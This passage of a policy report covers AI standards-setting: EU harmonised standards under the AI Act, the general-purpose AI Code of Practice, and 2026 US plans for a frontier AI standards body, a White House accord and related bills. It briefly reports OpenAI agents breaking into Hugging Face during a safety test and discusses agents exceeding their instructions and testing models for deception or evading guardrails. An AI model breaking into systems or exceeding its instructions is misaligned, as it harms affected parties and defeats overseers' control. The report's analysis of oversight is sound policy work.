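| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026, publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026, publication listed for May 2027 |

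The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The other dates come from CEN-CENELEC's draft of *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its catalogue entries for *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, and *prEN 18229-1*, on logging. Based on the target dates in those entries, the cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry about eight months late and the logging draft more than 15 months late.

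JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The published ones include a document on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The committee is also preparing a guide to how the AI Act standards fit together.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the first standard "changes everything", which is a strong claim for a quality management standard. The standard gives companies a recognised way to meet Article 17, but a maker of recruitment software still has to wait for similar help with risk management or cybersecurity.

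### How late standards delayed the law

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a month before that date. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

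The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Companies would have faced legal duties without the documents meant to explain how to meet them, and lawmakers decided that this burden was too great.

The new dates leave little spare time. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard comes out at the end of May 2027 and its citation takes as long, companies will have about three months to rely on it before the first high-risk rules apply. They can start work from the draft, but the text could still change.

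The delay also gives some products a lasting exemption. In general, if a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For example, a recruitment program could qualify if it launched in November 2027, but not if it launched a month later. A company that keeps replacing the underlying model would presumably lose the exemption fairly soon, but simpler products might keep it for years.

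Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were more cosmetic than real and had only given the EU more time, though JTC 21 was short of time. She considers the high-risk rules themselves too demanding, and late standards can't resolve that objection.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Its reluctance is understandable, since it would need to find the same technical knowledge without the committee. But relying on the committee means that most delays in its work also delay the law.

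### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. According to the Commission, a questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, which seems to show the opposite.

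Both could be right if many consultants described themselves as independent. Suppose 40% of the experts work for companies, 15% are consultants and the other 45% are neither. Business has a 55% majority if the consultants are counted with it, but only 40% if they are counted as independent. A consultant's clients matter more than the label "independent", and Corporate Europe Observatory's later complaint to the Ombudsman asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

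Outsiders can't easily check claims that participation is balanced. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting may not reveal who else took part or where those people work, unless the official minutes include that information or the person agrees. This rule may help people speak freely.

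EU law gives special status to four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. All four follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. ETUC, the trade union organisation, chairs the inclusiveness task group. Other groups, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part.

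Partner and liaison organisations can argue over the wording and comment on drafts, but they have no vote. Adam Leon Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries voted on the quality management draft, while 17 such organisations could only comment. In slides for a January 2026 seminar, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC said it could influence votes through the national bodies but didn't have 34 experts to send to them. It also has a formal right to give an opinion, which it called "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

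Money is the other limit. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, and ANEC €1.37 million. The Commission says EU funding mostly covers the four organisations' costs, but acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part remain obstacles. ETUC's grant might pay for four or five people, who have to cover machinery and protective equipment as well as AI. A large technology company can assign that many to JTC 21 alone. Small drafting groups of "already active" experts probably make this worse, because they favour those who could already afford to take part.

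CEN and CENELEC replied to the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. They cited a public website, a LinkedIn group and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. They also noted that anyone may comment through the national bodies during the enquiry. But their rules keep working documents within the organisations involved, so people outside the committee normally first see a draft after its main choices have been made.

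The Commission defended the strong role of industry, since companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because these would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good argument against banning interested parties, but not against publishing a list of them.

### Two court cases about private rules

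The secrecy matters more because the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has decided that harmonised standards are not ordinary private documents.

The first case began after James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell, and cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings. The builder paid for the repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. Because the dispute involved an Irish version of a harmonised standard, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret a text written by a private organisation.

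In October 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott* that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, since the Commission requests the standard, monitors its drafting closely and checks the result. The Court also held that the presumption of conformity didn't settle the contract dispute in the case. By the same reasoning, a company that follows EN 18286 could probably still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer whose software didn't work.

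If a standard is part of the law, people have a strong claim to read it without paying. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and the release of nickel. The Commission refused because national bodies earn money by selling standards, and it wanted to protect the standards organisations' commercial interests. A lower EU court agreed with the Commission.

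On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people can't know their rights and duties without access to the law. The ruling obliges the Commission to release such standards on request. But the Court did not decide whether copyright protects them, so people who obtain a copy may not be free to put it online.

Sellers were already listing EN 18286 before the Commission cited it, on pages such as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Now that it has been cited, anyone should be able to get it from the Commission for free. If many companies do, the national standards bodies will lose sales income, and someone else will have to pay for standards work.

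*Public.Resource.Org* concerned finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory also wants the minutes, agendas and experts' affiliations, and its complaint led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry in September 2025. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for the standard-setting process or its results. The Ombudsman found this position difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The Commission then accepted that it must monitor the work closely, but maintained that the technical content was up to the standards bodies.

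The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the ruling on free access doesn't cover drafts or minutes. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho replied that the Court had taken no position on such documents. She seems to be right, and the question may need a new case. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, although her requests carry some political weight.

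### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. This was quicker than waiting for harmonised standards. The AI Act's duties for developers of these models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code. More than 1,000 people and organisations took part, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

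Work on the Code began on 30 September 2024, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025. It was about ten weeks late, but the process took just over nine months. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic" risks such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

More than 20 companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

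The legal duties apply to every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, and the AI Office said it would focus on checking whether signatories follow it. A company that hasn't signed must show compliance another way and can expect more questions. The Commission may take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

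Signing the Code of Practice does not create a presumption of conformity. The preamble to the 2026 regulation states this and describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". In a dispute, a signatory would therefore have a weaker position than a company that followed a cited standard. Under the AI Act, companies may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

Writing the Code quickly also left some of it open to interpretation. Commitment 8, for example, requires developers to divide responsibility for serious risks between four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company might assign oversight to a board committee, ownership to the head of each model project, support and monitoring to a central risk team, and assurance to internal auditors. More than a year after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility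 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still analysing how to interpret the commitment, and offered developers a detailed checklist.

The Code also shows that a small group of experts can finish a text in nine months when it controls the wording and doesn't need national bodies to approve it. But officials chose those experts, while JTC 21's national bodies at least have to vote.

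### Legal force and speed

The European method gives companies a better reason to use a standard than most voluntary toolkits do. American agencies prefer private standards too, but a standard cited in the Official Journal helps a company in all 27 EU countries without a separate rule or contract. A public authority also reviews the private committee's work before it gains legal effect. The Commission can refuse a weak standard, and Parliament can object if the Commission accepts one. GIFCT's members, by contrast, can add entries to their database without any outside check.

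The Commission cited EN 18286 about three years and five months after its first request. This may be fast, since The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for setting a European standard at six years. In October 2026 the Commission proposed rules with clearer deadlines to bring the average down to four years, about as long as ChatGPT has been available to the public.

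Such a slow procedure suits rules about record keeping or complaints better than tests of AI agents, which soon go out of date. The enquiry on EN 18286 alone took 12 weeks, and at the recent pace, about two dozen versions of Inspect come out in that time.

A standard could get around this by requiring companies to use the latest version of an outside test, but whoever maintained the test could then change what the law required in practice without a new check by the Commission. The October proposal would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions. To suit AI tests, those conditions would have to let maintainers add a new attack within days but stop them from quietly lowering the pass mark.

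## The 2026 plans for a frontier AI standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would revise its tests every few months, whereas European standards take years to write. He wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without federal oversight. At the end of that month, the White House and six companies signed an accord in which each company promised to set its own safety controls and hire its own auditor.

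### The June executive order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that asked AI developers to let officials examine their most capable models early. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these examinations. A developer would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together. A power company, for example, might then use the model to find security flaws in its own systems before attackers could. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but Trump abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

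The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency selects using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Other dangers don't count, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through growing a virus would fall outside the order.

The order also says that it does not authorise any licensing or permit requirement for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless thought, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the arrangements. That seems likely for any company that also wants federal contracts.

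On 4 August officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, described discontent among smaller labs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, also objected. Its analyst Juan Londoño argued in *Cato’s Londoño* that a voluntary and unpublished framework would not reassure anyone.

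Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it is harder to see why the procedure has to be. A start-up that can't read the framework doesn't know when the government might contact it or what officials may do with its model.

### The companies' offer at Evian

On 17 June, two weeks after the order, G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives at their summit in Evian, France. Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different national rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." These quotations come from *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank whose donors include Google and Meta.

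Brookings pointed out that one set of rules would suit the companies, because it is cheaper to satisfy one regulator than seven. It still thought the G7 should accept, with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable.

The commentary took its models from finance. Countries that fail the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, can be blacklisted. National regulators enforce the Basel Committee's rules on how much capital banks must hold. (Central bankers set up the committee in 1974. Brookings wrongly says the G7 created it after the 2008 crisis, which is when its third set of rules came out.) Both organisations write rules and leave the punishment to states and markets, so an AI body's standards could be enforced in the same way even if it had no power to fine companies.

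Brookings also wanted standards on how AI companies behave in the market, such as whether they let outside developers connect to their models or buy enough computing power. These problems are real, but they would probably be too much for one organisation to handle alongside safety. Engineers who are good at testing a model for hacking ability have no special insight into whether a cloud provider treats its customers fairly. Even a body that dealt only with safety should have seats for civil society, because people without a product to sell should help decide how much risk is acceptable.

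### Hassabis's design

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body under federal oversight, much like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, which would need to be substantial to attract world-class engineers and pay for large-scale testing.

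The standards body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each. A model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and the organisation that built it would be a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis expected the title to carry prestige. The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their computers, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

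A Frontier Lab that planned to release a model on 1 June would give it to the standards body by about 2 May. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on any tests that involved national security. Testers would measure how much the model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious threats, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safety guardrails. They would also check some of the lab's practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping the model's written reasoning readable by humans. If a critical vulnerability were found after the release, the lab would work with the body to fix it.

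At first, labs would submit their models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would cover foreign models and open models, which anyone can download. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Hassabis suggested updating the tests every quarter at first and dropping those that had become too easy. Frontier Labs would help write the first ones. Later the standards body would write its own held-out tests, which no developer would see in advance. Holding tests out guards against overfitting, in which a model does well on familiar questions but lacks the general ability they are supposed to measure. If a model refused 98% of dangerous requests in a published test but only 80% of similar requests in a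 held-out one, the published test would have been badly misleading.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis described this, the most ambitious part of the design, in half a sentence.

The thresholds could be a weak point. Hassabis wanted the benchmarks to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Suppose a model counts as frontier-class if it completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. After a year most new models can do that, so the body raises the figure to 85%. A model that completes 80% is now exempt, even though it is better at hacking than many of the models reviewed in the first year. Defences will have improved too, so the exemption may sometimes be reasonable. But a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus is no safer because other models can explain it better. For dangers like this the threshold should stay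 fixed, which means more models will need a review every year.

The review also applies only when a company plans to release a model, so it would not cover a model that the company used only for its own research. The UK AI Security Institute is already worried about this kind of internal use. American rules could also stop a company from selling a foreign open model, but they could not easily remove copies that people had already downloaded.

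### Maintaining tests and controlling releases

The body would maintain a toolkit of benchmarks, assessment protocols and recommended practices. Hassabis also wanted it to encourage a market of third-party auditors, who would help write new tests. Small developers exempt from review could benefit if the body published the toolkit and the tests.

As a gatekeeper, the body would decide whether a company could release a particular model, which would change how companies treated the tools. If failing a test has no consequences for a developer, its engineers have good reason to report a faulty question and suggest a better one, but if failure delays a release that would bring in $300 million a month (an invented figure), its lawyers will dispute the scoring. The body would need an appeals procedure, detailed records of every decision, and a rule about which quarter's tests apply to a model submitted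 in the last week of March. It would also have to keep its best tests secret, so outsiders could not use or check them.

The two roles could instead go to different organisations. In software security, MITRE runs the catalogue of flaws, and a federal agency orders other agencies to patch some of them by a deadline. MITRE therefore has no deadline to defend when a vendor objects to an entry. For AI, a standards body could maintain the tests and report the scores, and a public authority could decide what score was good enough. The body's engineers would still see how the newest models performed, which they need to keep the tests up to date. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, so setting the passing score suits an authority that voters can influence.

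The timing of the move from voluntary to compulsory review matters as much as who makes the decisions. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, has called for a roadmap to mandatory rules. Hassabis said formalisation "could quickly follow" once the protocol was shown to work, but he did not give a date or say who would judge whether it worked. If the labs had a large say, they could delay compulsory review for years by finding faults in the tests.

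The EU's experience shows why someone might prefer a condition to a fixed date. The EU set a date for its high-risk rules, but the standards were late and lawmakers had to postpone the rules. A roadmap could avoid both problems by requiring an independent panel to report on a set date whether the tests are good enough, and by giving a regulator interim powers if they are not.

### Amodei's agency and Altman's limits

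Amodei has called for a federal agency able to block releases. Creating one would require an act of Congress, whereas Hassabis's standards body could begin with the companies' consent. In the long run, developers might find the two similar, since neither would let them release a frontier model that had failed the tests. The main difference is who employs the examiners. An agency's examiners would answer to officials and depend on Congress for their budget, which can be small; NIST's center gets $10 million a year. An industry-funded body could pay much better, but its salaries would come from the companies whose models it judged.

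Amodei has also pursued the voluntary route, calling on AI companies in September to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Altman has been more specific about what the rules should achieve than about who should run them. Stan reported that in a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would slow down and asked for national and international standards. OpenAI also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covered a 30 November post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Altman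 and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Somebody would have to measure whether a model had reached such a limit, so Altman's idea also needs an organisation that competing companies trust. All three executives want rules that bind their rivals as well as their own companies. This is partly self-interest, because a company that slows down alone loses customers. For the same reason, even a sincere voluntary promise by one company may not last.

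### The stalled draft order and the Standards Authority

The White House considered a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an executive order. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the work stalled, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Stan wrote that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, and both accounts could be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

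On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). There was pressure to act quickly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, and tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

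The Authority's planned work has four parts, according to 李. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last task could be very useful, because a promise like "We will test for dangerous capabilities" can mean a week's work by two people or three months' work by thirty.

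The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. NIST's center already tests frontier models, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add more tests. If both organisations test the same model, the developer will want to know which result counts.

The group was considering people from both parties and from outside politics for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Its list included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. The group had not yet approached some of the people on the list.

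Independent scientific advisers would be hard to find, because almost anyone who knows the subject extremely well will have ties to organisations in the field. Beth Barnes, one possible adviser, runs the evaluator METR, so she might help to set the terms on which the Authority certified it. Paul Christiano, another possible adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises NIST's center. The Authority could manage such conflicts by publishing its advisers' interests and excluding advisers from decisions that affect their own organisations.

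By early December the companies did not appear to have announced a charter, a chief executive, a list of members or a firm launch date. The September reports describe the intended work fairly clearly but leave most of the Authority's structure unspecified. The table compares the plan with the one Hassabis published ten weeks earlier.

| | Hassabis's proposal (July) | Standards Authority (September) |
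|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Yes | No |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
| Testing | Works with agencies and National Laboratories | Supports outside testers; may also test models itself |
| Models covered | Any that meet the benchmarks, including foreign and open ones | The same in principle, but probably not Meta's or many open models at first |
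| Force | Voluntary, then required for release in the US | Enforcement powers not set out |

### What federal oversight would have added

Without the government, the Authority can't require anyone to join or to submit a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are setting it up, already favour common standards. Meta, whose chief executive opposed the draft order, is not expected to join the first round. A body like this could still improve its members' safety work, but it would have the least influence over companies with little interest in safety.

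The public would also lose its formal chance to object. The SEC takes public comments on FINRA's rule changes, but the Authority could make its own rules without consulting anyone outside. Some people in the industry told The Information that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-source developers. Suppose it required every frontier model to have a monitor that can cut off a user's access. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply in weeks, but a developer whose users download the model could not comply at all and would have no public agency to complain to.

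A less obvious benefit of government supervision is that it can protect an industry body from antitrust claims, as two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers and refused to explain why. The Court let the dealers' antitrust claim succeed, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC supervised those commissions.

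An unsupervised Authority that refused to certify an auditor would be closer to the first case. The legal risk would be greater if its members agreed to slow down together, since a court could see this as competitors agreeing to keep a better product off the market. The 2004 Act that protects open and balanced standards organisations might cover the Authority's technical standards if the Authority admitted a wide enough range of members, but it would be much less likely to cover a joint pause. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's design therefore depends heavily on the federal role that the September plan left out.

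A private body independent of the government would not have to change its name or priorities after an election, as NIST's center did, and it could start sooner. But to use classified knowledge about weapons in its tests, it would still need agreements with the agencies that hold that knowledge.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. Three of the Authority's planned functions overlap with work the Forum has promised or studied since 2023. The companies should explain why they need a second organisation, and the best answer would be that the new one can report that a member has broken its commitments or refuse to certify an auditor.

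### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after news of the Authority, Trump and six company leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, were not among them. The four commitments were:

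1. Set up strong internal controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).
2. Give an internal team enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems.
3. Have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work.
4. Form a committee of the company's board to review the internal and external auditors' reports.

The accord stated no penalties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

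Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The experts they cited disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

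Events at OpenAI support the sceptics on one point. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them. An internal team is little use if it can only send warnings. The second commitment seems intended to address this, but each company will decide how much authority its team has.

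The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps help enforce the promises, because it can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the Commission.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

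| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a timetable for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) |

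These dates are soon enough to test whether the companies meant what they signed. But each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it has standards to audit, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The accord's "key areas" for monitoring were also not yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which drew on reporting by Semafor.

There will be six sets of standards. If one company allows its agents to exceed their instructions in one task out of 1,000, and another allows it in one out of 100,000, both auditors could truthfully report that the controls were working. The public would learn very little about which company was safer unless the auditors also published the limits. The planned Authority would provide common standards and a way to certify auditors, so the accord may give it its first real customers.

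Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, viewed the accord much more favorably than he had viewed the secret framework in August. He thought it offered a path towards self-regulation and was in many ways a positive step, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Unlike the framework, the accord is public, as Trump posted it on social media the same day.

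Incident reporting may no longer be voluntary. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary, describes a 9 October announcement that AI companies must report and fix security incidents, with no stated penalties for failing to. If that is right, the Authority's work on a common reporting format has become more urgent, because six companies could otherwise send the government reports in six different formats.

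### Three bills that would let the government block a model

By early December members of Congress had written three proposals that come close to Amodei's idea. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compared them:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
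|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Covers models before internal use as well as release |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Requires approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

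The SAFE AI Act would address two gaps in Hassabis's proposal. It would cover models that a company uses only for its own research, and it would let NIST's center limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. The government would therefore have the legal power to order the slowdown that an industry body could only coordinate. Most of the Act would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

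A standards body would still have much to do under any of these laws. Independent verification organisations need tests to run and agreed qualifications, and having each invent its own would be wasteful. The FRONTIER Act, which sets no federal safety standards, would depend most on private ones.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball. Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help the bills get hearings, but Trump could veto them.

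### Doubts abroad about a US-led body

Hassabis hoped that an American body would be the starting point for shared international standards, but other governments have reasons to want a body of their own. Even Britain, a close ally with probably the best public testing team in the world, lost access to new American models for 17 days in 2026 after a White House request.

On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and some governments are making their own arrangements. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that in November Australia announced plans for six safety and security duties for frontier companies that want to operate there, and for a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Omelo reported in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*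 that Eswatini has opened a centre for AI standards that aims to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments.

Held-out tests make the problem worse. If an American body announces that a model has passed, a regulator in Canberra can't examine the questions, repeat the test, or tell whether it covers what Australians worry about. A model might refuse dangerous requests much less reliably in Swazi than in English, and an American review could easily miss this.

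The argument for starting in the United States is that most of the leading developers are there, and only they can provide their models before release. A country that insisted on its own tests might have to wait until after release to run them. An American body could make its results more acceptable by letting trusted foreign institutes hold some of the secret questions, run them on the same model and publish their own scores. The British and American institutes have already tested models together without a new treaty, so this wouldn't need one either. But the US government would have to promise that the access won't disappear again, and a private Authority can't make that promise on its behalf.

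## Who should decide, and why developers would adopt

If the companies launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, it will have no legal power. Outsiders would have to accept that it is entitled to set rules, and developers would have to decide that following them is worthwhile. Researchers have studied both problems for decades, though mostly in other industries.

### Three grounds of legitimacy

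Legitimacy is a body's claim that others should accept its right to decide. Writing about the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy based on people's participation from legitimacy based on good results. Vivien Schmidt later added a third source, the quality of the decision-making process between the two. A standards body can therefore base its claim on who took part, how it decided, or how well its standards work.

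These grounds can conflict. Suppose a body needs a test of whether models help people make a nerve agent. Four chemists with security clearances might write an excellent one in a month, but the public could not take part or read the test. An open committee would do better on participation and procedure, but developers could then train their models on the published questions. Speed can also conflict with consultation. If a body revised its tests every three months and allowed 90 days for comments, each comment period would end just as the next version was due.

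*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) distinguishes acceptance by the companies that use a standard from acceptance by society. A standards body can easily have the first without the second. The paper also points out that technical standards contain value judgements. A benchmark for bias, for example, has to assume an acceptable level of discrimination, and a statistician has no special authority to choose that level.

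Adding participants helps up to a point, but beyond that each new member makes agreement harder and adds little legitimacy. A body with secret tests could also earn some trust by publishing questions when it retires them, except any that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then judge the quality of its work, though a year late.

### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards, even if imperfect, are the best available way to govern AI and work better than existing regulation. Companies can attract expertise that governments can't afford, since a new AI PhD may earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry. Private standards also cross borders more easily than laws do.

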